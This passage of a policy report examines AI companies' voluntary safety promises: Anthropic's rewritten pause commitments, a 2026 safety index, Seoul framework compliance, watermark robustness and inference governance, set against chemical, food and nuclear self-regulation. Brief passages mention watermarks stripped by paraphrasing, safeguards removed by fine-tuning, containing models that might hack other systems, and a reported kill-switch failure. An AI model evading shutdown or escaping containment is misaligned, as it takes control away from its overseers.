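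- **Limits on acting alone.** RAND, a research organisation, had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the two-firm example with an outsider and a large *t*, except that Anthropic counts public safety among the payoffs. It concedes that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

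Instead of the general promise, Anthropic made narrower ones that depend on its competitors. The two that involve delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace or greatly speed up a large team of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
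| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard at a comparable cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Each promise has a weakness. A company that delays because it is ahead uses up its lead, and the promise then lapses. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive company can release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic had five such competitors and was 90% sure that each was careful, independently of the others, it would be only 59% sure that all five were, which is less than the two-thirds that even the mild version of the example requires.

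### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's old promise always included an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace it to a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say the 2026 revision changed the baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

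Few outsiders had understood the promise to be conditional, and Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to think it wasn't. The blogger Zvi gives examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Zvi concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made future coordination harder among developers and with governments. He still thinks admitting the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the policy later.

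Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that one purpose was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, which didn't require ironclad commitments, only that falling short would be embarrassing. There is some evidence that this worked. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025.

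Embarrassment restrains a company only while people expect it to keep its word, so the defence depends on the trust that the rewrite damaged. But Williams and Freund note that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exit, it would have been tempted to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest change to a promise that the company wouldn't have kept. They add, however, that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that the risk is unacceptably high, published while the model stays on sale, will attract much less attention.

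In return, Anthropic offers more of the information that calculated trust depends on. It promises to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Trust from experience also depends on stable terms, but by 8 July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy, about one a month.

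Anthropic's later six-week delay in training its next model is partial evidence in the company's favor. Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended and costly period, but six weeks is arguably too short to count. Rivals also can't plan around restraint that a company hasn't promised in advance.

### Clauses that loosen when a rival moves first

OpenAI had added a similar exit ten months earlier, in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, it must first confirm that the risks really have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

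Such a clause can deter cheating. In the harsh version of the example, a firm gains by racing alone only until its rival follows, so a credible warning that the rival will soon follow removes most of the gain. The successful companies in Han and colleagues' simulation behave in much the same way. But the clause cannot deter an outsider that was going to race anyway. One careless release by such a company would entitle every developer with a similar clause to relax at once. Even if each stayed a little more careful than the outsider, the outsider would in effect set the standard.

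Since then, the leading companies have made their support for a pause conditional as well. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), all of them attached the condition that well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

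Companies in the mild version of the example would make these statements, since they want to restrain themselves and lack only confidence in one another. Companies in the harsh version would make them too, because a firm that intends to race also gains if it can persuade its rival to stop. Actions that a company planning to cheat would not want to take are better evidence. One example is Anthropic's decision in September to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for others, as part of its proposal to pace the frontier.

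### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June. They used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. An A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

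| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | What the reviewers found about its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | A pause now depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Requirements can change with competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Earlier pause commitments effectively void |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Pause commitments weaker than before |
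| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | None published |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No link between thresholds and decisions to release |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | None published |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | None published |

(The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C.)

The reviewers' main finding on trust is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". The timing doesn't support that for OpenAI, which added its exit clause before Anthropic's rewrite, though after Anthropic had broadened its own in October 2024. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges that DeepMind's April 2026 update improved the framework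 overall but still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

The grades deserve some caution, because the institute couldn't verify what companies reported about themselves and kept individual reviewers' grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. A different panel might well have given higher grades. But the finding about pause pledges depends much less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

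Mistral's objection also doesn't explain why it had no published framework. At Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu.ai) had promised to publish one by February 2025, and neither had done so 16 months later. Their rivals could easily see this because the promise was one of the few in the series with a deadline.

The panel wants companies to restore the promise to pause and to honour it whatever their competitors do. Anthropic answers that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers in front. The two sides differ mainly on whether anyone would follow. If a pause by the leading company persuaded governments or rivals to act, it could be worthwhile, but if the others overtook it, the company would get the zero in the table. No frontier developer has yet tried a long unilateral pause, so the evidence can't settle the question.

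### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies and governments also need to trust each other. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon would accept no restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that by late February 2026 Anthropic had rejected the demand for unrestricted use and given up the contract. Anthropic refused in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. Zvi credits the company for refusing, and argues that a stand taken now deserves more confidence than a promise to take one later.

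The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Officials can use this label to exclude a supplier on security grounds. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

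The Pentagon wanted a guarantee that Anthropic would not interfere with a model once soldiers depended on it, and Anthropic wanted one about how the military would use the model. Neither could observe the other's conduct. In June, an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

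The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for voluntary safety commitments in general. To keep a promise to monitor and correct its models after release, a developer must be able to change, restrict or withdraw them. If the government treats that ability as a security risk, it has a reason to prefer suppliers that promise less. xAI, for example, has offered the military its systems "without ideological constraints". The retaliation that the California court found could also lead companies to keep their limits vague, for fear of being punished for stating them publicly.

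The two sides made new promises to each other despite the dispute. Amodei signed the Accord at the White House four days after losing in the appeals court. That is only weak evidence of trust, because the Accord is not enforceable and signing it required them to give up little. In June, the Commerce Department had also ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, citing national security, so the company had good reason to appear cooperative whether or not it trusted the administration.

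## Feasible compliance: whether companies can do what they promise

Even a company that trusts its rivals and means to keep its word may promise something it can't do. When Anthropic stopped promising to protect the weights of more capable models from state-backed thieves, one of its reasons was that the highest level of security was not yet possible.

A promise is feasible if it meets three conditions. Someone must know how to do what it requires. The company must be able to afford to do it while competing with companies that may not. The wording of the promise must be precise enough for anyone to tell whether the company has kept it.

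The cost of keeping a promise depends on what rivals do. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 3 a year to run and slows its product, so that it loses another 5 in sales to rivals without the safeguard. If the company values keeping the promise at 6, counting its reputation and the laws it hopes to avoid, it won't pay the total of 8. If every rival adopts the safeguard, the company loses no sales and keeping the promise costs only 3. Some promises cost almost nothing whatever rivals do. This was true of recycling for European paper mills, but not for PVC makers.

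A company can also pass all three tests by promising what it already does. We therefore need to ask a fourth question, about additionality: how much of the promised action would have happened without the promise? Nobody has answered this systematically for AI, but public-health researchers have tried to for a scheme in England.

### England's food pledges

The Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations could sign pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, expected the Deal to bring faster and cheaper progress than legislation. By April 2015 it had 781 members.

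Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, evaluated six of the eight food pledges, which covered calorie labels in restaurants, front-of-pack labels, salt, calories, saturated fat, and fruit and vegetables. The Deal applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no comparison group. They used signatories' delivery plans, which explained how the companies would meet each pledge, to estimate what would have happened without the Deal. Raters read the plans independently, compared their judgments in pairs, and called in a third rater where they disagreed. They would count a plan to add 10% more vegetables to a company's dishes by a set date as a likely result of the Deal, but not a statement that the company had been cutting calories for years.

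The plans listed 312 actions:

| Raters' judgment | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a result of the Deal | 82 | 26% |
| Possibly a result of the Deal | 116 | 37% |
| Already done or under way | 114 | 37% |

The Deal therefore accounts for between 26% and 63% of the planned actions. The true figure is probably nearer 26%, because the raters took the plans at face value, which favoured the Deal.

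Salt is the most striking case. Nearly half of the signatories to the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the raters credited the Deal with none of those plans, probably because the Food Standards Agency, a government body, had been pressing the industry to cut salt since the early 2000s through publicity and voluntary agreements. That earlier programme coincided with a 16% fall in average salt intake.

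The Deal did worse outside food. In a later paper, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) estimated that the Deal had probably brought about 15% of the actions on physical activity, 11% of those on alcohol and 7% of those on health at work. One business informant told them that 99% of the pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway". Part of their explanation is that companies rarely volunteer for something that puts them at a disadvantage, so they chose pledges that fitted their existing strategy and preferred informing customers to changing what they sold. The food pledges left out price changes, limits on marketing and an explicit target for sugar, which the researchers considered among the most effective measures. Companies could also stay out of pledges they expected to be costly. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and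 “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, 78 organisations joined the main salt pledge by 2015, but each of the salt pledges for caterers attracted only 9 to 15.

The pledges also failed the precision test. Companies did not have to report progress in a fixed form, and many reports were missing or incomplete. The 2014 reports that companies filed online overwrote those for 2013. Only one signatory to the calorie pledge compared its activity with what it had done before joining.

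Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the Deal's food network, told the trade publication Just Food that she welcomed the evaluation and that the Deal had achieved a huge amount. The evaluation doesn't rule that out for some companies, because it rests on judgments about short documents, and a company with little guidance on writing a plan could have understated what it was doing. But 114 actions that were already done or under way are hard to count as achievements of the Deal.

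Many AI developers already had internal safety teams when they promised in the Accord in September 2026 to have them, so raters using this method would put much of that promise in the bottom row of the table.

### How the 2023 signatories scored

Wang and colleagues ran the fullest test of the White House commitments, scoring all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They used only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model documentation and bug bounty rules. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

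Two of the researchers separately scored every indicator and backed each decision with a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). No other company scored above 53.3%. Apple came last with four points (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

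The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Individual companies' scores support this explanation. The early group consists of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum plus Inflection, which scored only 36.7%, level with the weakest of the September signatories. Without Inflection, the early group's average rises to 74.4%. One company can't prove much, but signing early doesn't seem to have helped Inflection. The other six are large developers that belong to the Forum and build the kind of model the commitments described, and we can't tell from the scores which of these traits mattered.

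The companies kept some promises much better than others, at least on paper:

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI origin | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or images to mark |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 12 showed safety research, 2 showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
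| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, 2 had an arrangement to share with the government |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% | 8 used outside testers, 2 covered all the listed risks |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 scored zero |

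(The paper's abstract gives 17% for model weights, with 11 companies at zero. The difference is Palantir, which the detailed scores credit with all three points.)

The pattern fits the cost test fairly well. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Far fewer published safety evaluations, which may contain unfavorable results. Joining a forum is easier than giving a government agency access to a model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give that access.

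The scores may be too low or too high. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company that scored zero may have done nothing or may have acted without disclosing it. Secrecy about how model weights are protected may even be prudent, because detailed descriptions of security measures help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scoring was also generous in places. The eight companies with no audio or images to mark received all four watermarking points by default, which added about 13 percentage points to each one's total. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

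Companies and outsiders also disagreed about what counted as keeping a promise. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding bug reports but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

An earlier check reached similar results using the companies' own answers. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had kept the commitments, and six answered. She found more progress on testing, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, reporting to the public and letting outsiders report flaws. Neither check measures additionality, which is whether companies changed anything because of their promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six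 months after making a promise, which could show this.

### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments were more precise because they had a due date and a list of contents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked the results when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Of the 16 signatories, ten had failed to fulfil every component publicly, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, though it credited several with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

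By December 2025 more companies had published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12. Ten came from the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, and the others from the coding company Magic and from Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes four signatories that have not published a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The remaining two signatories are IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

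A framework must also contain the thresholds and stopping conditions that the companies agreed to at Seoul. METR's tally shows which policies contained them:

| Element | Published policies that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

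Taken together, the rows show that only six of the original 16 signatories had all three in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count is generous because METR recorded whether a policy contained an element but did not grade it. It is also out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause in February 2026 and others had weakened theirs by July.

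Even a published threshold may be too vague to test. Anthropic's policy at the time set one threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's comparable threshold refers to "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline makes OpenAI's threshold somewhat easier to apply, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about what counts as meaningful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's index urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable or quantitative. It also noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

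Microsoft reasonably defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework by arguing that the science of measuring AI risk is young and that a fixed number might suit one model but not another. A numerical threshold is useful only if the test behind it is reliable, and Anthropic has already found that its quick tests of biological knowledge can't show whether the risk is high or low. METR reports that xAI's policy relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting those thresholds to release decisions. A company can therefore meet the precision test in how it measures a danger but not in how it commits to respond.

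The Seoul commitments probably led to some action that companies would not otherwise have taken, although the effect differs between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so promising to have one required nothing new of them. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the number had risen to 12 by December 2025. Some of that growth is surely due to Seoul and its deadline. But by then California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks, and the EU's code of practice called for measurable risk tiers. The index attributes the fuller versions that appeared in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

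### Watermarking

Wang and colleagues gave the promise on watermarks the highest average score of the eight, but companies can keep that promise without achieving its purpose.

A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that a detector can find. In text, the usual method is to bias the model's choice among likely next words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but software with the key can detect. In 2023 the companies promised "robust mechanisms" for marking audio and visual content but did not define "robust".

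In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025, since revised), Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday tested on a small scale whether watermarks survive ordinary handling. They generated five samples each of text, audio, images and video, watermarking the text with Google's scheme and the other media with three of Meta's. They then altered each sample in two ways, for example by paraphrasing the text, speeding up the audio, compressing the image or adding noise.

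| | Unaltered samples detected | Altered samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The tests used few samples, and for several media they had to use openly available models instead of the companies' products. Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance. It seems technically possible to mark images and video in a way that survives at least casual edits, but marks on text and audio do not yet survive them. The 2023 promise covered both images and audio, so a company could have kept the part about images but had no reliable way to keep the part about audio.

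Without a shared standard, a watermark that survives compression and one that disappears when someone speeds up a clip both count as compliance. Both companies can truthfully announce that they watermark their output, and a customer or regulator can't tell the two apart. A standard would have to specify which edits a mark must survive, how often a detector must find it, and how often the detector may raise a false alarm. Even a low false alarm rate matters when a platform checks many items. For images and video, the researchers set the detector to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 unmarked items. At that rate, a platform that checked a million photographs taken by people could still wrongly label up to 10,000 of them as AI-generated.

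Companies have little reason to write such a standard alone. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation whether or not the watermark works well. A strong watermark costs more and may drive users to a competitor that doesn't use one. Publishing the detector would let outsiders verify the watermark but also help people remove or forge it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI held back its text watermark for years. The one it introduced in 2026 applies only in the EU or to users who opt in, and outsiders must apply for access to the detector.

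Legislation hasn't yet filled the gap. The EU's AI Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The accompanying code of practice names no technique because no single one has all four properties. Until common benchmarks exist, providers test their marks by their own methods. California has moved the start date of its own transparency law to match the EU's.

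Vague wording in a law or promise can be acceptable. The US Clean Air Act, for example, leaves out limits for individual pollutants and instructs the Environmental Protection Agency to set them. Nemecek and colleagues cite the US government's system for encryption products, in which a published standard sets the requirements, accredited laboratories test each product, and agencies buy only those that pass. They want technical requirements, independent testing and enforcement for watermarks too. The three would operate together and inform one another, but regulators can't set thresholds until shared benchmarks exist. Although researchers have already built benchmarks for text, images and audio, no institution has yet adopted one and made companies use it. An industry body such as the planned SAFA could do this for its members, but a company that wanted to sell unmarked content could decline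 to join.

### Promises that a company can't keep alone

Much of what AI companies now promise concerns models in use, and the technology for governing these is further along than one might expect. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of governing inference (running a trained model to answer requests), grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari used evidence from four commercial providers to rate each method on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was one point more cautious on the other two.

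Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms already have their basic technology in commercial use. But the top rating means only that the technology exists, and Ansari finds that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. In self-regulation, that company also made the promise. If a dishonest company promised to serve only the version that passed its safety tests, it could lie about which model it was running or tamper with the system meant to prove it, so a check that needs its cooperation can't show that it kept the promise. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a company backed by a capable state.

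Other measures fail because the company lacks control. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, meaning retrain it, can remove its built-in safeguards, though controls on the platform that hosts it may survive. Cloud providers could check who is renting computing power, as banks check their customers, and researchers have proposed that the American government require this for advanced AI development. A provider that did so voluntarily could lose customers to one that did not. Inference is also harder to check than training, because providers handle huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few large contracts, and reading those requests intrudes on users' privacy. Ansari adds that no single country can establish shared certification across borders, so a group of six companies certainly cannot.

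Capabilities also change after release. Users can get more from a model by running it many times on the same problem, or by giving it tools and memory so that it acts as an agent. A company can therefore keep a promise to test its models before release and still miss what users later enable them to do.

Companies are therefore best placed to keep promises about ordinary customers, such as blocking dangerous requests or suspending abusive accounts, because there the company is cooperating and monitoring the customer. The Accord's promise that models won't hack into other systems is harder to keep, because the company has to contain its own software. Ansari's analysis covers developers, companies that deploy models, users and people who modify them, but does not treat the model as a possible adversary. Early evidence on containment is mixed at best, as the kill-switch failure of September 2026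 showed.

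## Monitoring and sanctions: who checks, and what happens to a firm that defaults

A company that can keep a promise may still break it if nobody would notice or if it would face no consequences. A firm that cares only about money complies when the chance of detection, *p*, times the loss from being caught, *L*, is at least what it saves by doing less than it promised. Without checks, *p* is close to zero, and without sanctions, *L* is too.

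### Why an unchecked programme attracts firms with something to hide

A lack of checks can also make a programme more attractive to dirty firms than to clean ones. Suppose lawsuits, inspections and boycotts cost a dirty chemical firm 10 a year and a clean one 2. Joining an industry programme halves those costs, because members can say that they follow accepted practice. Membership costs 2 a year in meetings and paperwork. Joining saves the dirty firm 5 and the clean firm 1, so only the dirty firm saves more than it spends on membership.

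Inspections can keep dirty firms out. If inspectors expose a dirty member with probability *p*, and it loses 12 when exposed, its expected gain from joining falls from 3 to 3 − 12*p*, which is negative once *p* is above one-quarter. When dirty firms stay out, membership is good evidence that a firm is clean. Customers may then reward membership, which gives clean firms a reason to join.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call an unchecked programme a "smoke screen" because it makes its members look alike. This works only while outsiders can't measure what each firm does. The Accord's signatories include Anthropic, which had the highest score in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and xAI, which got an F. A customer who knew only that both had signed could not tell them apart.

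### Responsible Care

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment. The industry association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explained the weak enforcement, since it limits the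 penalties competitors can impose on one another.

To measure the effect, King and Lenox used the factory emissions that companies must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level predicted by its size and branch of the industry. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, which together owned about a third of the factories.

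Members were larger and better known than other firms. They also worked in dirtier branches of the industry, and polluted more than their size and branch predicted. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but it was non-members whose improvement sped up after 1990.

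The study is better evidence that members reduced their efforts, or at least did nothing extra, than that dirty firms joined to disguise their poor performance. The association made the programme compulsory for its members, and many of the dirty firms already belonged. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier firms joined later or that cleaner ones left. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

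Firms that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by using pressure on one of a company's plants to study another. If local officials press a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana is then more likely to come from membership. The study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in members' pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose relative to the others'.

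The study's method assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If it does, pressure in New Jersey would also reduce pollution in Louisiana and make membership look more effective than it was, so this error would not explain the finding of no benefit. The study covers the years before 2002, when the programme had no outside certification.

### When firms that police themselves improve

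Some firms do keep their commitments to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had made such a commitment. Facilities were more likely to keep it when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's sense of obligation but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

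This seems to conflict with the European recycling cases, where firms volunteered because they feared a law. But a threat may get firms to sign up without getting them to make much effort, because it brings in firms that only want to avoid the sanction. Inspections raise the chance that somebody notices a breach. Inspecting competitors also gives a careful firm less reason to fear that careless rivals are undercutting it.

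This evidence suggests that an AI developer with a history of broken promises is the least likely to keep a new one. xAI, one of the Accord's six signatories, had published only a draft of its safety framework when the Seoul deadline passed.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The US nuclear industry has the best-known scheme that does check its members. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how the institute changed the industry. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all the utilities.

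The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the institute as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. The scheme worked as follows:

1. **Inspection.** About 20 people inspected each site every two years and spent two weeks there. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other plants for that one visit. None of these visitors could come from the utility under inspection.
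2. **Grades.** The institute graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% received a 1, and only 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4.
3. **Peer pressure.** Once a year the institute's president showed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
4. **Insurance.** The utilities' mutual insurer could see the grades and charged better sites less. A utility that left the institute had to prove that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover.
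5. **The regulator.** The institute met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. The regulator had its own inspectors at the plants and could shut them down.

The institute had a budget of $99 million in 2010, or about $950,000 a reactor. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

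From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious safety problems, including employees asleep on the job, at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They inspected again, met the managers and wrote to them, but were not satisfied with the response. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to close. The institute then convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

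People in the industry credit private pressure more than the regulator. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the institute's success to the active participation of top executives and to harsh but private reviews, not to federal authority or costly penalties. The Peach Bottom case only partly supports this. The institute found the problems, and its criticism helped to remove the managers, but years of private pressure had not fixed the plant before the regulator closed it. King and Lenox, citing Rees, also stress the regulator's role, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

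The industry's reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal, and workers' collective exposure to radiation also fell sharply. But every utility joined the institute at about the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement was due to it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

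The scheme also has gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. The public doesn't see the grades. In 2002 corrosion badly damaged the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Later reviews blamed this near disaster on failures by both the plant and the regulator.

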